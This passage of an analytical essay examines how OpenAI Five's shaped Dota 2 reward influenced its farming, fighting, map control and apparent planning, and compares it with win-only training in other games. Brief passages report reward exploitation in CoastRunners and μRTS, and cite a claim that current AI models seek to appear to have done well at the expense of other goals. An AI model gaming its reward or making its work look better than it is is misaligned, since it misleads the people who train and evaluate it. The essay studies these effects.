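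The penalty also differed in kind from the rewards that derail agents, because a hero can reach level 25 only once in a game, whereas the bicycle collected its bonus on every lap. OpenAI's earlier *Faulty reward functions* describes another such reward, which led an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners to put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success. An error that an agent can exploit repeatedly is much more dangerous than one it rarely meets, and the level-25 bug is evidence only about the second kind.

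Beating amateurs was also a lenient test. OpenAI concluded that an agent can beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs", so victories are not reliable evidence that a reward is correct. The chart that OpenAI published compared the faulty code with a version that fixed several bugs at once, including rare crashes during training, so it doesn't show how much the level-25 penalty alone hurt performance. OpenAI did not report a run that differed only in that penalty.

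Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models seek to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, and attributes much of this behaviour to a patchwork of motivations that performed well in training. If so, a model can do well on the tasks its trainers score and still have learned something they did not intend. That could also have been true of OpenAI Five, and its win rate alone would not have revealed it.

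## Did its farming follow the payments?

OpenAI Five's farming followed its rewards only in part. It started farming early in its training, as one would expect from the reward for gold, but it farmed poorly for a long time. Several of its habits with gold came from hand-written scripts or the rules of its practice games rather than from the reward.

The evidence about OpenAI Five's playing style is limited. Berner and colleagues say that the style is difficult to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. Instead, they give a general sense of human players' comments. Few of those comments include numbers, so it is usually possible to tell whether a habit fits the reward weights, but not whether the weights caused it.

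### Last hits and neutral creeps

According to OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, farming appeared after several hours of training from random parameters. After several days, the heroes regularly walked to their outermost towers to farm and tried to steal the opponents' bounty runes, pick-ups worth gold. Both habits are consistent with the reward weights. The training code subtracted the enemies' average reward, so stealing a rune helped a team both by adding to its own gold and by keeping that gold from its opponents.

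The farming was not very good, though. Blitz, a professional Dota 2 commentator, watched the test matches and rated the program's last-hitting at about the level of the median player. OpenAI called it weak. Under the 2018 weights, the killing blow on an ordinary melee creep earned a hero about 0.37 in reward on top of what it would have received for experience anyway, so the incentive to improve was strong. But rewarding a skill doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it well. A last hit depends on timing one attack against the damage from several other units, and the network of June 2018 had a quarter of the memory units of the one that beat OG. The same version could beat semi-professionals, so its strength must have come mostly from something other than last-hitting.

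OpenAI also noticed that the program gave up gold from farming to group up and attack towers, as professionals often do, and took this as a sign of long-term planning. The reward weights allow a simpler explanation, since an agent could prefer towers to creeps without looking more than a minute ahead. A tier 1 tower brought the team a total reward of 11.25, about as much as 23 melee creeps under the 2018 weights, and two-thirds of that came while the tower was still losing health.

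Some gaps in its farming lasted until the end. In a Reddit Q&A with OpenAI's team in April 2019, shortly after the match with OG, a player asked why the program left a single creep alive in its own neutral camps. A camp refills on a timer only if it is empty, so the leftover creep blocks the next group and its gold. A team member with the username nadipity replied that it was unclear whether the agents understood the rules for clearing camps, and even less clear whether they understood the timers.

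The network had received the time until the next neutral creeps as an input since October 2018. It still had not reliably learned a basic farming technique, even though it was rewarded for gold and the gold it lost was only a minute or so away. This case is evidence that the program did not collect all the rewarded gold it could have.

### Early fights and later farming

Berner and colleagues report that early in the main training run, the program preferred large group fights to accumulating resources for later. If it gained an early advantage, it could win in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided fights, the program fell far behind and could not recover, and its losses often took more than 45 minutes.

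The list of matches roughly supports this. In August 2018 OpenAI Five played eight games against strong human teams. Its three wins, all by human surrender, took 17 to 25 minutes, while its five losses took 36 to 52 minutes.

OpenAI Five was rewarded for every unit of gold, but it also received a large reward for killing heroes, which could draw it away from farming. In the example figures for a level 5 opponent, the killer gained 0.85, and the victim's death penalty added another 1 to the killing team's total because the training code subtracted the enemies' rewards. That 1.85 equals the reward for about four melee creeps under the 2018 weights and about eleven under the final ones. A team lost the same amount when one of its own heroes died, so the reward favoured fights it expected to win.

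Self-play may explain why the program kept fighting anyway. Because the opponents' reward is subtracted from a team's own, a team that neglects farming loses reward only if its opponents farm more than it does. In most training games the opponent was the same network and fought just as readily, so neither side lost reward for the creeps it missed. The program had rarely faced opponents that avoided fights and farmed, as some human teams did.

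The rules of the practice games may also explain much of the program's reluctance to stop and farm. Until mid-August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas normal Dota 2 gives each team a single courier that can die. OpenAI traced what it called the program's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to these extra couriers, which brought a constant supply of healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

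As training went on, OpenAI Five still relied on large group battles when it was ahead, but it began to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. In October 2018 it beat the professional team Lithium in two games of more than 48 minutes each, a result that would have been hard to predict from its summer record.

The program may have switched to farming when behind because it learned that a losing team needs gold for better items before it can fight. But the reward alone would also produce the switch. A unit of gold earned the same reward whether the team was winning or losing, while fighting became less rewarding for a weaker team, since each death subtracted 1 from the reward and gave gold to the opponents. An agent with no interest in the final result would still have had reason to farm when behind. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the two explanations.

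### Which heroes got the gold

The June 2018 version gave its support heroes a generous share of resources. OpenAI defended this as good strategy, saying it made the team's damage peak sooner and so let it win fights and finish the game quickly. Later versions concentrated resources in their strongest heroes, as human players commonly do.

The reward for gold cannot explain the later habit on its own. Suppose either of two teammates could collect 100 gold, which earns a reward of 0.6 before the adjustment for time. With team spirit τ, the collector receives (1 − τ) × 0.6 plus a fifth of τ × 0.6, and each teammate receives only that fifth. A hero that leaves the gold to a teammate therefore gives up (1 − τ) × 0.6, which is 0.42 when team spirit is 0.3 and 0.12 when it is 0.8. When team spirit is 1, the hero gives up nothing, because all five heroes receive 0.12 whoever takes the gold.

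At low team spirit, each hero had a reason to compete for gold, which would tend to spread it around. The habit of giving gold to supports in June 2018 may have been partly left over from that stage of training, although team spirit had risen close to 1 by the end of that experiment. At full team spirit, a preference for giving gold to the strongest heroes had to come from the gold's later effects. A hero that turns gold into damage more efficiently will win more fights, take more towers and kill more creeps.

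This is the best evidence in the program's farming that it had learned to use gold as a means to other things. It is weaker evidence that the program used gold to win, because the later kills, towers and creeps were also rewarded directly.

People had also built some of the concentration of gold into the scripts. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, who writes under the name Tortedelini, for the guides and item builds they used. Human guides to core heroes list expensive items that make them hit harder, while guides to supports usually do not. A network that learned to direct gold towards the heroes with better item builds would get the human division of labour from the scripts.

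Another script reinforced the division by deciding which heroes bought shared items such as wards. It relied on a small component added to the network, which predicted each hero's final rank in net worth within its team. OpenAI modelled the script on human play, in which the heroes who will end up poorest buy these items. Heroes predicted to end up poor therefore spent some of their gold on the team.

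The first game against OG, the world champions, gives a rough measure of how evenly OpenAI Five shared its gold. According to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), the richest and poorest heroes on OpenAI Five's team ended the game just over 7,000 apart in net worth, compared with over 18,000 on OG's team. The final version may have learned to concentrate gold to some degree, but it shared gold much more evenly than OG did in that game.

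The comparison comes from a single game, and the winning side had more successful fights, which gave its supports gold. The Game Haus acknowledges this but attributes much of the difference to style. The program's supports killed the enemy as fast as possible and let whoever landed the killing blow collect the larger share of the gold, rather than holding back so that a core could get it. With full team spirit, the reward would favour this, because holding back risked losing the kill and brought no immediate gain.

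The second game was more one-sided. Mike Cook, who specialises in AI and game design, said during the match that OpenAI Five had four of the five richest heroes on the map after ten minutes. OpenAI released the replays for download, but Berner and colleagues do not report net worth, last hits or buybacks for either game.

### What the gold bought

Human players farm with particular purchases in mind, but a script did OpenAI Five's shopping. It bought each hero's equipment from a fixed list for that hero. Until a set time in the game, it also replaced consumable items, such as healing potions, whenever a hero used one up.

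The network could choose when to buy an item if a hero was near a shop. From December 2018, it also received the next item on the hero's list as an input, so it could in principle learn to farm a little longer when the hero could almost afford a powerful item. It could not choose a different item, for example by spending its gold on armour instead of damage.

On Reddit, nadipity explained that OpenAI's team tried different scripted purchases, compared the win rates and kept the better option. Because the scripts already spent gold sensibly, the network only had to learn that heroes with more gold became stronger, which is much easier than working out what gold can do.

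The team kept the scripts because the agent had already reached superhuman performance and handing each action over to the network was risky, though Berner and colleagues believe the agent could have played better without them. Sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use a new action, and then lost other skills that depended on using it well. The team let the network learn to swap items between its active slots and its backpack. According to a colleague of nadipity's, the network did this no better than the script, and the team removed the feature before the match with OG because training had become unstable.

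### Using things up

The final version used consumables and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people do. Human players tend to save both in case a better opportunity comes.

Using potions and spells freely instead of hoarding them fits the reward closely. Healing from half health to full earned a hero 0.56, more than the reward for three melee creeps, while an unused potion earned nothing. Replacing the potion took gold but didn't reduce the reward, and the script placed the order anyway. Casting a spell lowered the reward, but the hero regained it as its mana came back, and there was no reward for keeping a powerful ability ready.

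Some of the apparent extravagance came from heroes' limited item slots. According to nadipity, when the courier delivered an unwanted item, the hero often used it immediately, especially if its slots were full. Another team member suggested that heroes sometimes placed several wards on the same spot for a similar reason, to make room for more valuable items. A human player would have moved the unwanted items to the backpack, but a script controlled that for OpenAI Five.

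The program was also less careful with wounded heroes. Berner and colleagues credit it with judging well when an attack by a hero with little health was worth the risk. According to The Game Haus, in the first game against OG the program's Crystal Maiden was surrounded and below 10% health when she cast her strongest spell. Her teammates arrived, and OG lost three heroes while the program lost one.

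The weights make that trade easy to justify. By the earlier example, each kill raises a team's total by 1.85 and each death lowers it by the same amount, so three kills for one death add a net 3.7, as much as about 23 melee creeps under the final weights. A hero at a tenth of its health had also already lost most of its health reward, and it would presumably get that reward back on returning to life with full health. The lasting losses from dying were the penalty of 1, the gold and experience that went to the killer, and the time away from the map.

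### Buyback and Divine Rapier

Human teams usually save buyback for important moments late in the game, because spending gold to revive a hero early on delays that hero's items. Having it in reserve can decide a match. GosuGamers reported that when the program beat a strong human team in August 2018, the humans conceded the second game after losing their last barracks with no buybacks available.

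At that time a script still decided when the program's own heroes bought back. Berner and colleagues also thank Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy", so at least one idea about keeping gold in reserve came from a person. OpenAI's first attempt to hand the decision to the network failed. The network was worse at it than the script, and because heroes on both sides were now wasting buybacks, the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused them. The team then phased in the network's control, slowly raising the share of training games that used it from none to all. If the agent's TrueSkill fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

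By the first game against OG, OpenAI Five was using buyback in a way that surprised people. OG's kills about five minutes in lowered OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* describes the early buybacks as a way to keep up the pressure, and Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* lists them among the unconventional methods that helped OpenAI Five win.

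The gold reward did not discourage early buybacks, whereas a reward for net worth would have fallen by 1.8 for a buyback costing 300 gold. Buying back also let a hero return sooner to collect gold and experience and defend its towers. The network still had to weigh these gains against the items the gold could have bought later. An agent rewarded only for winning would have faced the same choice, so the early buybacks cannot show which reward was responsible.

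Whether the early buybacks were good play is also uncertain. Player.One quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that in test games "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". But the program was winning nearly all its games by then, so a win after an early buyback is weak evidence that the buyback helped. Alex Irpan (2019) thought the match might have shown that early buybacks have value, but that the bot might also have been playing strangely and winning anyway.

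Divine Rapier was a risk that Rerun's agents handled badly, and the weapon made them worse. The reward didn't count losing an item or picking one up. Berner and colleagues suspect that the weapon's changes of owner made rewards harder to predict. If so, the swings in reward must have come afterward, as the new owner won fights and took the gold.

The agents' reward fell along with their TrueSkill, so the problem here was a failure to learn rather than exploitation of a badly chosen reward. According to Upcomer, the rules for the match against OG, the world champions, excluded Divine Rapier.

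## Was map control paid for or discovered?

OpenAI rewarded its agents for most of what map control leads to, but hardly at all for map control itself. A team that can move, see and gather safely over more of the map than its opponent will usually take more towers, barracks and Aegises. The reward covered all of these, and towers also brought gold. It had no term for standing in a good place, seeing more of the map or shutting the enemy out of part of it, so agents that behaved as if territory mattered must have learned that it led to something rewarded. Sometimes the connection was so direct that learning it took little foresight.

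Vision is the part of map control that the network is least likely to have discovered. When OpenAI described the network's playing style in June 2018, the network could not yet place wards, and OpenAI added that ability over the following weeks. At first the network placed wards badly. A single output chose both where a hero walked and where it put a ward, and OpenAI noticed that heroes often dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be heading, so its engineers split the output in two. The network's input included how much of each square in a ten-by-ten grid of the map was visible. OpenAI published no measure of how well the final version used its wards.

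### Giving up the safe lane

Each team has a safe lane, where it can farm at less risk than elsewhere on the map. This is the bottom lane for the team based at the bottom of the map and the top lane for its opponents. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that the program repeatedly sacrificed its own safe lane to control the enemy's, which moved the fighting to the side its opponents found harder to defend.

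Professional teams had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years. Blitz, the commentator who watched the test matches, said he had learned it after eight years of play, when the professionals on Team Liquid told him about it. The program had no human games to copy it from. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) quotes Brooke Chan, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the program came up with the tactic through self-play.

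The tower rewards gave no direct reason to swap safe lanes. If each team destroys one of the other's tier 1 towers, every hero gains 2.25 and loses 2.25. But agents did have a reason to disrupt the enemy's farming, because the training code subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own. With team spirit at 1, each hero's reward rose by 0.12 if its team collected another 100 gold or if the enemy team collected 100 less. Teams usually send their most important farmer to the safe lane, so losing it costs them a lot of gold. An agent could therefore learn the tactic by pursuing gold, without valuing territory.

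The lane swap is the best example of discovery in OpenAI Five's use of the map, because the program still had to find the tactic, and a hero that leaves its safe lane immediately gives up creeps. But OpenAI did not report how often the program swapped lanes or how much it helped, and the rules at the time made swapping easier. Extra couriers helped heroes stay far forward, and both teams played the same five heroes, so the program had only one matchup to learn.

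### Moving heroes around

Human teams tend to assign heroes to areas of the map and reassign them only occasionally. The final version of OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more often, according to Berner and colleagues, who give no counts. OpenAI noted in June 2018 that after several days of training, the program was already moving heroes around the map to gain an advantage in the lanes.

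The reward had no term for moving, but it let heroes move with little loss of reward. With team spirit at 1, a hero that leaves its lane to join a fight elsewhere loses no immediate reward if a teammate takes over its creeps. A human player who leaves a lane gives up personal income, and human teams use fixed roles to decide who makes that sacrifice.

The program also had practical advantages. Each hero's network took in the whole visible map at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to see as much and then agree on a plan with four other people. OpenAI's engineers also gave the network a separate output for choosing where to teleport, because teleports are so rare that training on more common actions would otherwise have overwhelmed learning to aim them. The extra movement may have been good strategy, but it may also have been a habit that only players who coordinate this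 easily can sustain.

### Grouping up to take towers

OpenAI Five often gave up farming to attack towers as a group. OpenAI based its strongest conclusion about planning on this behavior, which it saw as support for its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

A rough calculation shows how far ahead an agent had to look for the habit to be worthwhile. Suppose all five heroes push down one lane and abandon the other two, and each lane receives three melee creeps and one ranged creep every 30 seconds. Under the 2018 weights, a team that would have landed every last hit loses about 0.14 in reward per second by abandoning those two lanes. A tier 1 tower is worth 11.25 to the team. Without discounting, the push would be worthwhile if it took less than about 80 seconds.

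With discounting, the break-even time t for an agent with horizon H satisfies:

11.25 × e^(−t/H) = 0.14 × H × (1 − e^(−t/H))

The left side is the tower's reward, discounted because it arrives at the end of the push. The right side is the farming the team gives up during the push. OpenAI's June 2018 system started training with a horizon of about 67 seconds, which gives a break-even time of 53 seconds, and finished with one of about seven and a half minutes, which gives 74 seconds. A horizon more than six times longer therefore raised the break-even time for grouping by only about 20 seconds.

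OpenAI did not publish this calculation, and it uses creep values from a later version of the game. It also favours farming, because it ignores the gold from the tower, delays the whole reward until the tower falls, and assumes perfect last-hitting, though Blitz rated the program's last-hitting about average. Even so, an agent that looked barely a minute ahead had good reason to give up creeps for a tower. OpenAI's finding that agents with longer horizons won more games is much better evidence of long-range optimisation than the grouping is.

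### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage of the project, Berner and colleagues noticed that the agents had developed a preference for staying together, all five in a single lane, and fighting any opponent who came their way. They describe this as a large local minimum, meaning a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different strategy would be better. Staying together earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the agents lost the resources in the other two lanes.

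Assuming the same creep waves, the two empty lanes would supply about 620 gold a minute. To make up for all the reward available there, the group would have had to kill a level 5 hero roughly every 13 seconds. Early agents could not have come close to collecting all of that reward, but even a fraction of it would have been hard to replace by fighting.

As with the program's early preference for fighting, self-play may have hidden the loss, since the opponents presumably neglected the same lanes. A single hero that left to farm would have made its teammates fight four against five, and could have met all five enemies alone. Several heroes would have had to change their behaviour at once to break the habit.

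OpenAI's engineers responded by adding lane assignments. At the start of each training game, they assigned every hero to a random subset of the lanes, and until a randomly chosen time they penalised it for leaving them. The network received the assignments as input. In the final list of rewards the penalty is 0.15 per second, so a hero lost as much reward in 15 seconds in the wrong lane as it gained from a tier 1 tower. In matches against people, OpenAI allowed every hero into every lane.

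This penalty was the only part of OpenAI's reward that depended directly on where heroes stood. It also gave the agents some help with the tactics OpenAI admired. Lane assignments, already in use in June 2018, put heroes into arrangements that the agents might never have tried on their own. The assignments were random, so they did not teach the safe-lane trade, but they may have made it easier to find.

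The lane assignments may have been unnecessary. OpenAI later compared training with and without them and found that they provided little benefit. Agents may have been able to stop crowding into one lane on their own, or the later training setup may never have produced that habit. The comparison measured skill, and Berner and colleagues do not say whether the agents trained without assignments still bunched together.

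The one-lane habit also weakens OpenAI's interpretation of the tower attacks. OpenAI listed the "5-hero push" among the high-level strategies its agents learned with further training. But five heroes walking down a lane together look much the same whether they are following that strategy or are stuck in a habit that makes them miss two-thirds of the map's lane creeps. Telling these apart requires knowing what the agents would have gained elsewhere, which OpenAI did not publish for any of its matches.

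### Creep blocking

Creep blocking is a small example of fighting for position. At the start of a game, a player walks in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so the two sides' creeps meet closer to the player's own tower, where fighting is safer. OpenAI's 2017 one-against-one program learned this through separate training with a reward specifically for blocking, not from the ordinary reward.

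A later model learned to creep block without that reward. According to OpenAI, a team member left a two-against-two model training while he was on holiday, to see how much a longer run would improve it. When he came back, it had learned the skill without any special guidance. OpenAI reports this only for the two-against-two model, though The Register attributes the skill more broadly to "the new bots".

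This is an anecdote about a single run, and OpenAI didn't report how often the model blocked or how long it took to learn. The model may well have had the usual rewards for gold, experience and last hits, which are all easier to get close to one's own tower. But the anecdote shows that rewarding a behaviour doesn't prove that the agent needed the reward to learn it. OpenAI had rewarded creep blocking in an earlier program, but this model apparently learned it through more training without that reward.

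### Reading the network's memory

Watching replays can't settle whether an agent plans an attack on a tower or just deals as much damage as it can over the next few seconds. To investigate, Berner and colleagues added small networks that predicted later events in the game from OpenAI Five's running memory.

One of these predictors estimated the chance of winning, and OpenAI also used its estimates to choose heroes. OpenAI had added it in late June 2018. OpenAI reports that in the August match against a strong human team, it put the program's chances at 95% after the heroes were chosen for the first game, when human observers thought the line-ups were about even. The program won that game in under 22 minutes. Before the third game, for which the audience had picked the program's heroes, the estimate was 2.9%. It rose to 17% at one point before the program lost.

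Another predictor estimated, for each hero and each enemy building, whether that hero would soon help destroy it. OpenAI blocked this predictor's training from changing the rest of the network, so learning to predict attacks could not itself teach the agent to make them. The win predictor's training did change the rest of the network, but it had very little weight.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, describe the method in more detail. All three had worked on the project. They trained the predictors on the same 34-second pieces of game that OpenAI used for training, and a tower might fall long after such a piece had ended. For each step t, they therefore set the target y as follows:

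y_t = max(γ × y_(t+1), x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. If the piece ends before the event, the predictor's estimate at the end replaces the unknown future. The discount γ is 1 − 1/900, which gives a horizon of two minutes. A tower that will fall in 30 seconds then has a target of about 0.78, and one that will fall in 90 seconds has a target of about 0.47.

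Raiman and colleagues trained predictors on versions of the network from different stages of training. They chose thresholds on 4,000 self-play games and tested the predictors on 1,000 others. Predictions of the team's own objectives, such as destroying a tower, were best at version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. With later networks, correct predictions also came earlier. The paper's summary describes planning "minutes before" the agent acts, but the figure in its results is 30 to 90 seconds.

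In the first game against OG, Raiman and colleagues show a prediction that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to take them. By then the predictions included towers inside OG's base, which the team attacked 29 seconds after that. In the second game, the predicted target was a tower at the top of the map, then one at the edge of OG's base. The second prediction disappeared when an OG hero arrived to defend the tower.

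Berner and colleagues describe two more moments from the first game. Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower in the bottom lane, and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. OG's heroes chased the two heroes away, the predictions fell to zero, and creeps finished the tower half a minute later. Later in the game, all five of the program's heroes attacked a tower in the middle. Just before it fell, several OG heroes came to save it. Most of the program's heroes went after them, and the predictions for those heroes dropped too.

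These examples may show plans forming and changing, but a predictor could also be right using only information about what is likely to happen. A spectator who sees five healthy heroes standing next to a damaged tower can predict that it will fall without knowing what they intend. The network's memory holds a great deal about the state of the game, so a predictor could learn to do the same.

Raiman and colleagues could also use the program's memory to predict when the opposing team would destroy the program's buildings, which the program certainly wasn't planning. Accurate predictions about its own attacks therefore don't have to come from a plan either. A useful comparison would be with a predictor that sees only the current state of the game. If reading the memory gave much better predictions, the memory would hold something beyond the visible situation. Raiman and colleagues compare different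 stages of training, but not these two kinds of predictor.

Better predictions would still not show whether the network uses the information. A more direct test would be to alter the memory so that the predictors pointed to a different tower, and check whether the heroes went there. Neither Berner and colleagues nor Raiman and colleagues report such a test.

The predictors also could not have detected much planning on the timescale OpenAI claimed. With a two-minute horizon, an event ten minutes away has a target of about 0.007, almost the same as for an event that never happens. Their results fit an agent that prepares for a tower a minute or so ahead, which is about as much foresight as the tower rewards required.

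## What happened when agents were paid only for winning?

OpenAI trained Dota 2 agents on a win-only reward at least twice, once in a one-against-one version and once with teams of five. Both agents became competent players, but they learned much more slowly than agents trained on the shaped reward. OpenAI rated both by how often they won and did not publish how much gold either collected.

### One against one

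OpenAI's 2017 program, which beat leading professionals in one-against-one matches, had a shaped reward that covered last hits, kills and similar gains. In June 2018, OpenAI reported a separate run that rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. The agent trained about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly levelled off midway, unlike the smooth learning curves the team was used to. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI equated with semi-professional play, while the best one-against-one program had reached 90.

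The 2017 program's match record gives a rough idea of what those 20 points mean. OpenAI noted that the program barely got its first win against a semi-professional tester on 8 July. On 10 August it beat Sumail, a top one-against-one player, by six games to none. So the win-only agent stopped at about the level the shaped program had reached a month before the shaped program was beating the best players, though the team may also have improved that program in other ways during the month.

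The run was also small, using 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors when OpenAI Five was using 128,000 and 256. OpenAI compared the run's rating with that of its best program rather than a same-sized run that used shaped rewards, so some of the gap may come from the amount of training or from extras such as the reward for creep blocking.

The one-against-one game is largely a contest for last hits in a single lane, so an agent that played it at a semi-professional level had very probably learned to take some, even though it was not rewarded for them. OpenAI gave no last-hit figures that would confirm this.

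### Five against five

Berner and colleagues ran a small test of the five-a-side game with all the intermediate rewards switched off and the horizon lengthened from 180 seconds to one hour. A win-only agent needs a longer horizon because a win 25 minutes away counts for almost nothing with a 180-second horizon, compared with about 66% of its full value with a one-hour horizon.

The agent rewarded only for winning reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On the same scale, OpenAI's hand-written bot is rated 100 to 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG is rated 254. The agent consistently beat the hand-written bot, which surprised the team, but it needed far more games to reach that level than an agent trained on the shaped reward. In other small tests, which lasted about a week, some agents trained on shaped rewards reached 175.

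Learning from wins alone is slow because a single last hit barely changes the chance of winning. Suppose that 1,000 extra gold raises a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. A last hit on a melee creep brings about 35 gold, so it raises the chance by less than 0.2 points. The average result of n games varies at random by about 0.5/√n, which takes some 80,000 games to shrink to the size of that effect. With a shaped reward, the agent gets credit for the last hit immediately.

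However, training doesn't have to work out the value of each creep in this way. OpenAI's network also continually estimated the reward still to come, and the learning algorithm favoured actions that turned out better than the estimate. With a win-only reward, this becomes an estimate of the result. If richer teams win more often, the estimate should come to rise with a team's gold, so a last hit would raise it within moments, long before the game ends. Training would then reinforce last-hitting much as if gold had its own reward. But the network would first have to learn the connection between gold and winning from the results of finished games, which would take time.

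This is the most plausible way for a win-only agent to learn to farm, but Berner and colleagues did not report whether their agent learned this way. They watched some of its games and thought that it played the beginning less effectively than the shaped agent but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

That description suggests poor farming, because heroes spend most of the early game collecting gold and experience in the lanes. But it also fits an agent that farmed adequately and positioned itself badly or died too often. An agent rewarded only for the final result would tend to master the end of the game first anyway, because the actions there are closest to the reward.

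### What OpenAI did not measure

An agent could have reached the rating of 155 by farming diligently or by neglecting creeps and winning through fighting. Gold per minute, last hits and the share of the map each team could use would have helped to tell these apart, but OpenAI published none of them for either win-only agent.

The five-a-side test is also hard to interpret because the reward and the horizon changed together. A longer horizon gives an agent more reason to invest in gold early, but it also makes learning noisier, because each action gets credit for more events it didn't cause. The agent's weak early game could have come from the missing rewards, from this noise or from both. A shaped run with a one-hour horizon would have helped to separate these causes, but Berner and colleagues report none.

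The win-only agent probably still had help from human knowledge. Berner and colleagues say the two runs had otherwise identical settings, which would include the shopping scripts that made the value of gold easier for OpenAI Five to learn.

The agent was also nearly 100 points below the version that beat OG. OpenAI Five's farming habits changed a good deal over its ten months of training, and a win-only agent's might have changed as much. The two tests show that an agent can learn to play Dota 2 competently without a reward for gold, but they don't show whether the rewards made OpenAI Five collect more gold than winning required.

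### Rewards for harvesting in μRTS

Experiments in smaller strategy games come closer to answering that. One such game is μRTS, a simplified game that researchers built to test AI. Workers harvest resources and carry them back to a base, and the player spends the resources on more workers, barracks and combat units.

In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a shaped reward that they compare to OpenAI Five's. An agent got 10 for winning and −10 for losing. It also got 1 for each resource it harvested, 1 for each worker, 4 for each combat unit, 1 for each valid attack and 0.2 for each building. Winning rather than losing was worth 20 points, as much as harvesting 20 resources or producing five combat units. The team warns that, as with OpenAI Five, an agent can earn more by doing other useful things than by winning outright.

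The team kept the reward for winning low because very large rewards had seemed to make learning worse. The weights were therefore a compromise to help the agent learn, and did not reflect how much the team cared about winning. On one map, their best agent still beat every competition bot they tried. It used two workers to harvest and others to attack early, then switched to combat units.

The low weight on winning seems to have mattered in a later experiment on the same game. In *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023), the agent with the highest shaped reward in the comparison, 189.7, had the lowest win rate, 76%. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the shaped reward and argues that a reward difference of 20 between winning and losing was too small. That difference was about a tenth of the agent's total reward.

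Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, compared rewards more directly. They trained agents on the same μRTS tasks in three ways, with ten runs of each. The first group was rewarded only for the goal, and the second received a shaped reward. The third was also rewarded only for the goal, but at first its agents mostly carried out actions chosen by a separate agent that was learning from the shaped reward. The share of these actions then fell, in most versions to zero.

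In one task the goal was to produce combat units, which requires harvesting resources and building barracks first. Agents rewarded only for producing units made almost none. Agents with the shaped reward, which also rewarded harvesting resources and returning them to the base, averaged 9.57 units. But they harvested all the resources on the map before they started producing units. In the example game that Huang and Ontañón show, the agent had three units by time step 1,410.

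A guided agent in the same task had three units by step 890. Guided agents averaged 9.48 units, almost as many as the shaped agents, and they harvested and produced at the same time. Huang and Ontañón note that professional players also do this, which leaves them better defended against an early attack. The guided agents harvested without being rewarded for it because they needed resources to produce units. The shaped reward added the habit of harvesting first and leaving everything else until later.

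Agents that received guidance for longer kept harvesting everything before producing units, although nothing in their own reward favoured it. An agent can therefore learn a way of gathering from the actions it sees in training, and removing the reward for gathering does not necessarily remove the behaviour. The guided agents are also limited evidence of acquisition arising from a goal alone, because shaped agents had introduced them to harvesting.

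The other relevant task was to beat a bot that acted mostly at random. The shaped reward gave 7 for each combat unit but only 5 for a win. With a win counting as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, shaped agents averaged 0.08 and win-only agents −0.07. The best guided agents averaged 0.52, though their results varied widely between runs. Another version with shorter guidance did no better than the win-only agents.

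The guided agents that did best almost always learned to attack early with workers, which takes very little harvesting. In the example game, one was about to win at step 440. In the matching example, the shaped agent had built workers, barracks and combat units but still had not won at step 6,000. Other shaped agents also attacked early, but some concentrated on harvesting and production.

In this game, an agent rewarded only for winning gathered less than some agents rewarded for gathering, because it could win without the extra resources. This was largely because its opponent was weak. Against a good player, who can defend against a worker rush, the agent might have had to build up an economy first.

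### Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings, a mobile game with heroes, creeps, towers and last hits, is much closer to Dota 2. In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a program at the Chinese company Tencent to play it one against one, using a reward modelled on OpenAI's. The program received 0.008 for each unit of gold or experience and 0.5 for a last hit. The paper lists no separate reward for winning, but it gives a weight of 10 to the health of towers and the base.

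Unlike OpenAI, Ye and colleagues published resource figures. Their program won 15 of 16 games against five professionals, each playing a hero they specialised in. It collected 27% to 98% more gold per minute than each of them, and 20% to 57% more experience.

| Hero | Program's gold per minute | Professional's gold per minute |
|---|---|---|
| DiaoChan | 853 | 431 |
| DiRenjie | 869 | 607 |
| LuNa | 970 | 724 |
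| HanXin | 954 | 754 |
| HuaMulan | 945 | 654 |

The gold reward may account for only part of these margins. The program also killed its opponents more often than they killed it, and kills bring gold, so a program trained only to win would presumably have led on gold as well. Ye and colleagues did not report a win-only version, which they would have needed to measure how much of the lead came from the reward. They tested the effect of removing parts of the network and of training on incomplete games, but always with the same reward.

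A public research tool based on the same game later rewarded gold too. The reward table in *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) gives 0.006 for a unit of gold, −1 for dying and −0.6 for killing a hero, the same values as in OpenAI Five's reward. Researchers who keep these weights reward farming from the start, so it is difficult to learn from their agents whether farming would have appeared without that reward.

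### Generals.io

The clearest case of top-level play from a win-only reward comes from the browser game Generals.io. Two players each start with one base, called a general, on a grid partly hidden by fog. They capture land, build armies, and win by taking the other's general. Neutral castles also produce troops, but capturing one uses up 40 to 50 units.

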